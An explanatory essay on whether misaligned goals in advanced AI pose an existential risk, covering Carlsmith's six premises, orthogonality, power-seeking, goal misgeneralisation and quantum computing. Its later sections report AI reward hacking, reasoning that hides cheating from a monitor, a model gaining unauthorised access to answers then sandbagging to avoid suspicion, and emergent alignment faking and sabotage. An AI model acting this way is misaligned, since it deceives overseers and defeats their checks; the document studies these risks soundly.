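# Misaligned goals in advanced AI as an existential risk, and whether quantum computing would make alignment harder

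## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

An AI system is misaligned if it acts on goals its makers did not intend. The argument that misaligned AI is an existential risk concerns systems more capable than people. Because power is useful for almost any goal, a sufficiently capable misaligned system would have reason to gain and keep it. As a result, humanity could permanently lose control of its future or die out. The argument does not assume that the system is conscious or hates anyone.

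The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, makes the most emphatic version of the argument. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and its president Nate Soares set it out in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues more briefly that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the outcome to expect is human extinction. Many more researchers accept a weaker claim. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI counts as the three most cited living scientists in the field, all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that sets the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. A person could sign it without sharing MIRI's view, even if they put the chance of extinction at one in fifty. Others reject the argument outright.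 The reviewer in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* says that many people in the industry expect superintelligence to arrive and to be powerful but dispute that its goals must be harmful. The reviewer mainly doubts that such a system could become powerful enough to kill everyone.

People often add a second claim, that quantum computers would speed up AI development and leave less time to check whether the resulting systems are safe.

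### How developers make a model

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers write the procedure but not the weights, which start out random.

The first stage of training is pre-training, in which developers run the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. With text, the model's task is to predict what comes next. After each attempt, an automatic method called gradient descent adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the right answer more probable. The result is a base model, which has learned a great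 deal about the world but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training makes it one, partly through imitation of good examples but largely through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, a scoring procedure gives the output a number (the reward), and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring kinds of output become more frequent. The reward may reflect which answers human raters prefer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers then often connect the model to a web browser, a memory and other tools to make an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

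Nobody writes a model's goals into it directly. A user can type an instruction, and a developer can reward the model for following instructions, but training keeps whatever adjustments to the weights raise the score. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore call AI systems "grown, not crafted". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares training to giving a plant water, soil and sunlight without knowing much about DNA. Some engineers take offence at the suggestion that nobody understands AI. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the book's website, attributes the dispute to ambiguity about what is understood, because engineers know a great deal about the growing process but very little about the inner workings of what has grown. The *International AI Safety Report* also describes those workings as poorly understood, so the claim does not rest on MIRI alone.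 However, not knowing how a model stores its goals does not show that the goals are bad, since training might produce good ones that nobody can read.

### AGI, superintelligence, alignment, catastrophe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Writers use the term loosely, and Carlsmith (2021) says in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that it sometimes means no more than "you know, the big AI thing". A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best people in nearly every field.

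Alignment is the match between the goals a system pursues and those its developers intend or people endorse, and misalignment is a mismatch. These two standards can differ, since a system might do exactly what its developer intends even though almost everyone else abhors it. The argument about loss of control mostly concerns systems that meet neither standard. Carlsmith uses "misaligned" only for unintended behaviour that results from problems with a system's objectives, which excludes errors such as giving a wrong date because the model never learned the right one.

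An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future. A world in which billions of people lived comfortably under machines they could never again overrule would therefore count as one.

### From Wiener to Yudkowsky and Soares

The worry that a machine could pursue the wrong goal, and that people could notice too late, is much older than advanced AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, began with a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He warned that such machines work faster than their operators can follow, so people may understand a mistake only when it is too late to intervene. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles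 before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener wrote that anyone who uses such a machine had better be sure that its purpose is the one people really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect runaway growth in machine capability. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every person at intellectual work could design better machines, which could in turn design still better ones. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good describes the first such machine as the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) nonetheless held that human survival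 depended on building the machine early.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with harmless goals can still do harm. He expected advanced systems of any design to try to improve themselves, protect their goals from alteration, avoid damage and acquire resources, unless designers counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed two theses that have framed the discussion since. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, such as counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

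Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later defended the concern in books published in 2014 and 2019 respectively. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* lists both among the concern's leading defences. Russell calls one form of it the "gorilla problem". The fate of gorillas now depends on people, who are more intelligent, and people who build something more intelligent than themselves may end up in the same position as gorillas. Carlsmith discusses the same comparison with chimpanzees and finds it suggestive but "far from airtight". One reason is that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people can steer much of the process that produces AI systems.

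Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people steer the process but deny that they steer it well enough. They argue that training shapes outward behaviour but will almost certainly fail to instil inner drives that stay compatible with human well-being once a system has far more power than it had in training. This leads to the central claim of their 2025 book, quoted in Lawfare, that if anyone builds artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Bostrom's theses alone do not imply that conclusion, because they concern which minds are possible and what those minds would have reason to do. The book adds a claim about what machine learning produces in practice, and experiments can provide evidence about that claim.

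### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its great convenience is that it breaks the argument into steps that a reader can dispute one at a time. In plain words, the steps are that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks which confer power (scientific research, strategy, engineering, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that model the world well enough to represent what gaining power over people would bring about.
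2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, causing, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
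5. This power-seeking will grow, in total, until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probability that all of them hold is the product P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) and so on. Carlsmith put this at about 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later. The argument does not depend on a sudden leap in capability or a single dominant machine. Premise 1 requires systems that have all three properties at once, but they need not be superintelligent. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, makes plans, but it models nothing beyond the board. A text predictor can write an excellent business plan on request without planning to do anything itself.

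Evidence on premise 1 comes partly from models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The *International AI Safety Report*, which covers evidence up to December 2025, gives an estimate that the complexity of software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. Success at software tasks is only indirect evidence about ability in persuasion or political strategy, but longer tasks are harder to do without something like planning.

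Carlsmith gave several reasons to doubt premise 2. For example, translation and protein classification seem to need no planning. Most systems in 2021 also lacked either planning or strategic awareness, which he thought might indicate which kinds of systems would be in demand. That evidence is weaker now that developers offer agents for software engineering, research and customer service.

Most of the technical dispute is about premise 3. The orthogonality thesis supports this premise by rejecting the idea that a sufficiently intelligent system would arrive at good goals unaided, but it does not show that bad goals are likely. To argue that they are, defenders point to two ways training can go wrong. Reward hacking is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted the signal to measure. Goal misgeneralisation is learning a goal that fits the training situations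 but differs from the intended one in new situations. Verification, meaning evidence from testing, inspection or proof that a system is aligned, bears on both premises 3 and 4, because a misaligned system remains attractive to deploy only until someone detects the fault.

Instrumental convergence links a wrong goal to power-seeking, which means gaining or keeping more control over resources and options than a system's overseers want. Premises 3 and 4 both depend on this link. Without it, a misaligned system might still do great harm, but the harm would be like that of a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, as Carlsmith observes, but it does not try to spread or work against the people containing it.

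Premise 5 depends on how quickly capabilities grow and whether people correct course after early failures. A compute overhang, a stock of computing power that existing or new methods can suddenly exploit, matters here because it could make capability jump before anyone has prepared. Premise 6 depends largely on how "existential catastrophe" is defined. If permanent loss of control counts as one, the premise is true almost by definition. Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which requires an argument that a future under machines would be bad.

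### The two halves of the quantum claim

A quantum computer calculates using quantum-mechanical effects such as superposition and entanglement, which let it solve certain problems in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. The claim that quantum computers would make alignment harder combines two ideas. The first is that they would speed up the growth of AI capability, leaving developers less time for verification. The second is that they would make AI systems harder to inspect, because measuring a quantum state generally disturbs it. Mauritz Kop asserts both in *Quantum Event Horizon*, a June 2025 opinion post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion platform. He reports that many experts think AGI will require quantum computing, and he expects agents with quantum capabilities within three to five years, but he offers no calculation for either.

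Sevilla and Moreno (2019), in *Implications of Quantum Computing for Artificial Intelligence Alignment Research*, treat the two ideas separately and are far less alarmed. They think a quantum computer would speed up existing methods. This might create something like a compute overhang, but they do not expect it to yield new insight into how to build or align AI. They grant that there is no efficient way to read a quantum computer's state while it runs, which could make it harder to monitor an AI system from the inside. They conclude that quantum computing is unlikely to matter to the alignment research of their day, though they label this conclusion exploratory.

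If the speed half is true, premise 1 would come true sooner, and premises 3 to 5 would become more likely because there would be less time for checking and correction. Any other source of equally fast progress would have the same effect. The speed half could also be true indirectly. In *Quantum computers as an amplifier for existential risk*, Schiffer (2022) expects the main effect to come from simulating molecules and materials, which would speed up technology in general. The inspection half bears directly on verification and doesn't depend on faster progress, but it does require the AI system, or an important part of it, to run on quantum hardware. Using a quantum computer to help train a model that then runs on ordinary chips would not in itself make the model harder to inspect.

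## What it means for an AI to have a goal, and how wrong a goal must be to matter

### Four things that people call a goal

An AI system's "goal" may mean any of four things. The intended goal is what the designers want the system to bring about. The training reward is the score that training pushes up. The instruction is what a user or operator writes in the prompt. The pursued goal is the outcome that the system's behaviour steers toward, even when something gets in the way. Developers use rewards and instructions to try to make the pursued goal match the intended one. MIRI divides this task into outer alignment, which means choosing a training target that captures what the designers want, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue whatever target is chosen.

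Even a thermostat can show a mismatch between what its makers intend, a warm room, and what it does. It has no training reward, and its nearest thing to an instruction is the dial, set to 20 degrees. But it regulates the temperature at its own sensor, so a lamp just below it will keep the heating off while the room goes cold. Some people would deny that a thermostat has a goal. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reserves goals for living things because they act against disturbances. A ball rolls wherever someone pushes it, whereas a bacterium changes direction when it senses that food is getting scarcer. By that test the thermostat has a goal too, although it controls only one quantity and has only one way of doing so.

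MIRI uses the chess engine Stockfish to explain goal-oriented behaviour, by which it means persistently changing the world to produce a particular long-term result. This does not require feelings or desires. If an opponent blocks one plan, Stockfish switches to another, and it keeps playing to win whatever the opponent does. The four kinds of goal are almost the same here because the rules of chess define winning completely. They differ when a person wants something that the rules leave out. For example, an engine at full strength will beat a young child every time. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that an adult playing the child may choose to lose so that both enjoy the game.

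With a language-model agent, researchers can measure the gap between instruction and behaviour. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed a fairly small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a maze drawn in text and told it to reach a goal square one step at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the square in every run. The researchers then removed the door, leaving the key with no use. The agent still reached the square about 99 per cent of the time, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves took it towards the key. This tendency to go for the key was too weak to count as a rival goal, since it hardly ever kept the agent from reaching the square. It may come from training text in which keys usually matter.

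Arghal and colleagues warn that there is no established method for determining an agent's goals. An agent may miss a target because it lacks the ability rather than the goal, or it may have the wrong goal but behave well while that is useful to it. They therefore also looked inside the model using probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze and plans several moves long, and the agent's actions were broadly consistent with both. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the goal in the maze, and finding an unknown goal in a much larger model is harder.

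### Possible minds and likely minds

The orthogonality thesis concerns final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Bostrom states it as "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." He adds that this holds "more or less" and "in principle". A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a clever system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so the thesis is not about wisdom or moral insight.

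Bostrom's main reason for the orthogonality thesis is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire would also support the thesis, but Bostrom does not rely on it. Even if certain moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, a system could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to fully understand those facts.

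The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend this modest claim and then rely on a stronger one about which minds are likely, which makes hostile AI seem more probable than the argument warrants. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal, or one that respects people. MIRI goes further, claiming that most of the goals a superintelligence could have would be very bad for us. But we can't infer much about probability from a count of possible goals without knowing how training selects among them. Most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses, yet builders usually produce houses because they control where the bricks go. The stronger claim about which minds are likely therefore depends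 on MIRI's further argument that AI developers have nothing like that control over the result.

Existing systems give the strong claim limited support. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) notes that language models have become much more capable in three years, while several faults have persisted, including sycophancy (a tendency to tell users what they want to hear) and written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. So greater capability does not automatically bring good conduct. But sycophancy is very different from seizing power, and a fault can persist while becoming rarer.

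### Whether the argument uses two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon accept that a superintelligence could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis), but they deny that the two claims together establish an existential risk, because they think each uses "intelligence" in a different sense. They argue that a system people could not control would need general intelligence, the human kind in greater quantity, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. If both claims are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis looks false, because people reflect on their goals and change them. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is unclear how a system that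 only optimises moves within a game could threaten anyone outside it.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary, vastly improved Go program. Believers in the risk suppose that the program could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but that it would never think that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

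Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both claims. A superintelligent Go program could consider the thought that some things matter more than Go, but it would judge that thought by its only standard for what matters, which by assumption is winning at Go. The same holds for a decision about whether to change goals. If an AI built to maximise paperclips considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better aim, it has to compare the two aims by the number of paperclips that would result. By that criterion, keeping the old goal nearly always wins. Häggström allows for odd exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy all paperclips unless the first one changes its goal.

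Häggström also concedes a larger exception, which is that the AI might change its goal for moral reasons if objective moral truths exist, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels an agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute each of these conditions. Häggström doubts that all three hold but does not rule it out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it. An AI that acted on the true morality might still not spare humanity, because that morality might favour replacing people with something happier.

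His reply shows that the argument can keep one meaning of "intelligence" throughout, because an AI can fully understand an ethical consideration and still not act on it. However, he assumes that the system has a fixed final goal. When someone asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser could not come to see that ecosystems matter more, he answered that such an AI would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips in the first place. That is true by definition, but it leaves open whether the systems developers build have fixed final goals. Müller and Cannon admit that they could be wrong and think the risk deserves investigation. They also accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

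### The evolutionary critique

Heylighen, in an objection from August 2026, sees no reason for language models to want power and expects them to err towards servility. He traces values to the needs of living things, which must keep taking in resources and repairing themselves or die. Natural selection gave them a drive to survive and, in many species, to dominate rivals. Language models have no such history. Their makers select them for usefulness, and their goals come from their users.

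Heylighen also argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn values and knowledge together from the same human texts. This matters because of the frame problem, which is that no agent can examine every sequence of events that might be relevant to a decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than there are particles in the universe, and the real world offers far more options than chess. An AI that tried to judge everything by a single goal would never finish calculating, so it needs a way to pick out the few options worth considering. A language model does this using what it has learned from human writing. Heylighen thinks that this learning includes human ethics, so a language model asked to maximise paperclip production would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because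 nothing in its training makes that a plausible continuation.

The argument about drives does not answer Bostrom's case for self-preservation, which does not rely on an evolved drive. A system that places no value on its own survival may still need to keep operating to finish its task. A model may also have goals that do not come from its users' instructions, as in the maze experiment, where it pursued a useless key that nobody had asked for.

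The frame problem is a serious difficulty for an AI that weighs every possibility, but no successful AI does this. Stockfish faces an astronomical number of possible sequences of moves, yet it plays better than any person by searching selectively and estimating which positions are promising, a filter that contains no ethics. Heylighen could fairly answer that this filter works only for chess, and that the only known general filter comes from human writing. But a filter that selects what is relevant to a task may not exclude what is wrong. Heylighen imagines a model that tries to save a user's job by finding material with which to blackmail the user's boss. He expects guardrails to prevent this, but they would be unnecessary if learning from human texts reliably removed harmful options.

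His strongest point is that these systems now contain plenty of knowledge about human values, which early writers did not expect. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues that language models' moral understanding makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. This weakens the picture of AI as a genie that takes wishes literally. At least for systems that begin by imitating people, it also undercuts Bostrom's 2012 remark that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human-like values. MIRI's answer is that an AI can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. Both sides can accept that models understand human values, but they disagree about how far that understanding governs behaviour, especially after further training for other purposes.

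### Whether models are too incoherent to have goals

A system might also fail to pursue any goal steadily, good or bad. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and measuring how consistent their errors were. They used a standard statistical formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. The researchers define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error, a number from 0 to 1. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has a squared error of 9, all from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but all from variance, so its error-incoherence is 1.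 A model that consistently pursued a wrong goal would look like the one that always answers 7. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, among other tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Since models spend longer on harder questions, they also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were more scattered.

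Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made more consistent errors on easy questions but tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though this second trend was noisy. In a separate toy task, the researchers trained networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim at before they learned to reach it reliably.

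Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to fail through something like industrial accidents than by consistently pursuing a misaligned goal. If that held for systems more capable than people, it would weaken Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, that AI systems will seek power in harmful ways and that this will grow into permanent human disempowerment. Taking and keeping power requires a long series of actions directed at the same end, and random errors are not coordinated against the people trying to correct them. Accidents could still be terrible, and a sufficiently powerful system might cause an irreversible one, but the argument from instrumental convergence would no longer explain the danger.

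The results do not establish that much. Error-incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If error from bias falls from 9 to 1 and error from variance falls from 9 to 4, total error drops from 18 to 5, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%. A model with a steady goal can also make scattered errors, just as a chess player who is always trying to win may blunder in no particular pattern.

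Most importantly, the tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the training targets were not meaningfully wrong. The experiments therefore could not show what happens when developers reward the wrong thing. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias from wrong targets would then come to dominate as capability grows and other errors shrink. Developers can also reduce variance directly. When the researchers averaged several answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Averaging is less useful for an agent acting in the world, which often cannot undo an action and try again, but other kinds of error correction may help. The models tested date from 2025, and much more capable ones have since appeared.

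### Whether a nearly right goal is safe

Suppose a system steadily pursues a goal that includes most, but not all, of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this case mathematically. In its model, a robot changes the world on behalf of a person who cares about several features of it and wants more of each. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually has to give up some of one feature to get more of another. The robot's objective, or proxy, includes only some of the features the person cares about.

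Their first theorem holds that if the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level, even if the robot is not hostile to it. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy. This would raise its score, so the state could not have been final.

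One example of the model is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy the system optimizes includes only revenue and engagement quality. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same thing happens with every other pair of features. The early rise is a problem for testing, because a short trial would look like a success.

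The first theorem does not show that the final state is bad, because some things matter little even at their minimum. A second theorem gives conditions under which it is bad. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall far enough. For any given level of true value, if that feature's minimum is low enough, optimising the proxy will eventually bring true value to that level or below, whatever method the robot uses.

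To illustrate the conditions, suppose that people value four goods, each costing 1 per unit, and that an AI has a budget of 4. In the first case, true value is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts. The best plan is to buy one unit of each, for a total value of 4. An AI whose goal omits the fourth good spends the whole budget on the other three, buying 4/3 of a unit of each. True value is then 3 × √(4/3), or about 3.46. People lose about 13 per cent of the possible value, which leaves them as well off as if the AI had divided a budget of 3 evenly among all four goods.

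Now suppose that true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the amounts. One unit of each good gives a true value of 0. An AI with the same omission moves its spending to the first three goods, whose logarithms add up to at most 3 × ln(4/3), or about 0.86. But the logarithm of the fourth amount falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. With 0.01 units left, true value is about −3.75, and with a millionth of a unit left, it is about −12.95.

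The AI has the same goal and makes the same purchases in both cases, but people's needs differ. With square roots, more of the other goods can make up for the complete loss of the fourth, but with logarithms no amount can, just as no amount of food makes up for having no air. The danger of omitting a good from the goal therefore depends on whether people can do without it, which can't be determined by counting how many values the goal gets right.

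In this example, giving a good too little weight is much less dangerous than leaving it out. If the AI's goal in the logarithmic case includes the fourth good at a tenth of its proper weight, the AI buys about 0.13 units of it and true value falls to about −1.28, a real but limited loss. A guaranteed minimum also helps. If something outside the AI's control kept the fourth good at half a unit or more, true value would fall only to about −0.23.

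*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that no known case of goal misgeneralisation comes close to the degree of error needed for catastrophe, and that many of the known cases involve very simple systems. This is evidence that existing AI systems have not learned catastrophic goals, but it is weaker evidence about much more capable systems. The harm from leaving something out of a goal also depends on how much a system can do to pursue that goal. If a goal leaves out clean air, a recommender pursuing it does little damage to the air, but a system that runs most of the world's industry could do a great deal.

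Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing any feature that its proxy omits. With a suitable proxy, every gain in the proxy score is then a real gain, but designers would have to protect a large set of features they may not be able to list. The other is to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever people care about most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the robot does not waste resources and people still care about some features more than others. The robot must also change the world slowly enough for people to react and must not interfere with their ability to change its objective.

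## How training can produce goals nobody intended

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start with a robot that already has a flawed objective. Training can produce such an objective through reward hacking, where the reward is wrong, or through goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is right but the system learns a different goal. Developers can address reward hacking by improving the reward, but even a perfect reward does not rule out goal misgeneralisation.

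### When the reward is wrong

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, a post from December 2016, describes an early case from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race, but the game gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in one place, hitting the same few targets over and over.

Something similar can happen when developers train a language model to write programs. An automatic grader runs each program on a set of tests and rewards the model if the program passes. In most attempts the model tries to solve the problem, but in a few it writes code that merely recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Those attempts become more frequent because they pass, and the size of the training adjustment depends on the score, not on how the code earned it. If honest attempts at a hard problem pass 40 per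 cent of the time and cheating ones always pass, cheating earns two and a half times as much reward on average.

Developers can write better tests or hide some of them. They can also have a second model read the first one's written reasoning and penalise any plan to cheat, but this can backfire. When Baker and colleagues added such a penalty to training in 2025, models under strong optimisation kept cheating and wrote reasoning that concealed it (recounted in Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*).

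Recent models still cheat. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a test by the evaluation organisation METR that found more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model METR had tested with the same software. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. Unlike the boat, which had no concept of being evaluated, Mythos then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

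### When the reward is right

The standard example of goal misgeneralisation comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that started at the left of each level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and none for anything else, so the reward captured exactly what the designers wanted. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall.

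During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It had kept its skills in the new levels but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

The training data could not have prevented this. An agent that goes for the coin and an agent that goes right both score 10 on every training level they complete. Gradient descent works only from scores, so it cannot distinguish the two goals. More levels of the same kind would not help. The training set would have needed levels with the coin somewhere else, and it had none.

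Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal instead of the intended one if the substitute is easier to learn, either because it uses simpler features or because it gives more frequent guidance. In CoinRun, "go right" is useful at every step, whereas the coin matters only at the end. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love.

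A success rate can make an unintended goal hard to notice. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on a possible remedy, an agent trained on 100,000 levels still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the levels where it had been moved, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

To separate a wrong goal from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an agent's path through a level. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it is following a fixed set of responses with no goal. For a path τ, the probability under the first explanation is

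p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

where the sum runs over possible reward functions and η(R) is how plausible each one was beforehand. They calculate a similar figure for responses without a goal. If p_agent is on average the larger of the two and the agent earns little of the intended reward, they call the result goal misgeneralisation. This definition concerns which description fits the behaviour best, and several goals may fit. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall, for example, although further tests favoured "go right".

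Agents in other games learned different substitute goals. One was trained to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and nothing in its training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, it often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, because it had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself, even when the extra keys were worthless.

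The main objection is that these are toy cases that are easy to fix. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agent became far more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The 2023 paper's agent learned to go back for the coin after practising on the new levels without any reward information from them.

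These cures work well when developers know which features to separate. In CoinRun, someone had to suspect that the coin's position might matter and move it. A general assistant could learn many possible substitutes for the intended goal, and some are hard to separate from it. For example, helping users and winning their approval go together in most conversations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that salient features drive how goals generalise, after training agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and testing them in over 250 new environments. If this also holds for large language models, developers could narrow their search by looking first for substitutes based on the most salient features in training.

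### From cheating to a wider disposition

A model that learns to cheat on programming tests can also start to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own production training. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that this training had never rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned, cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code.

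The set-up was partly contrived, because the researchers told the model about the cheats and chose tasks where the cheats would work. But they rewarded the model for passing tests, not for sabotage, so the wider misbehaviour needs an explanation. One possibility is that a model which repeatedly does what it classifies as forbidden becomes more like a character who does forbidden things.

A countermeasure called inoculation prompting supports this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer breaks a rule, and much less of the wider misbehaviour follows. Højmark and colleagues call the remedy partial and note later evidence that it can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

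Good conduct can generalise from training in the same way. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and persisted under adversarial pressure.

### Whether models learn to please the grader

Training might also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards and do that, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. Meinke (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. The spinning boat exploited its reward without any concept of a reward. A reward-seeking model may still behave as intended if it decides against cheating only because it expects the grader to notice.

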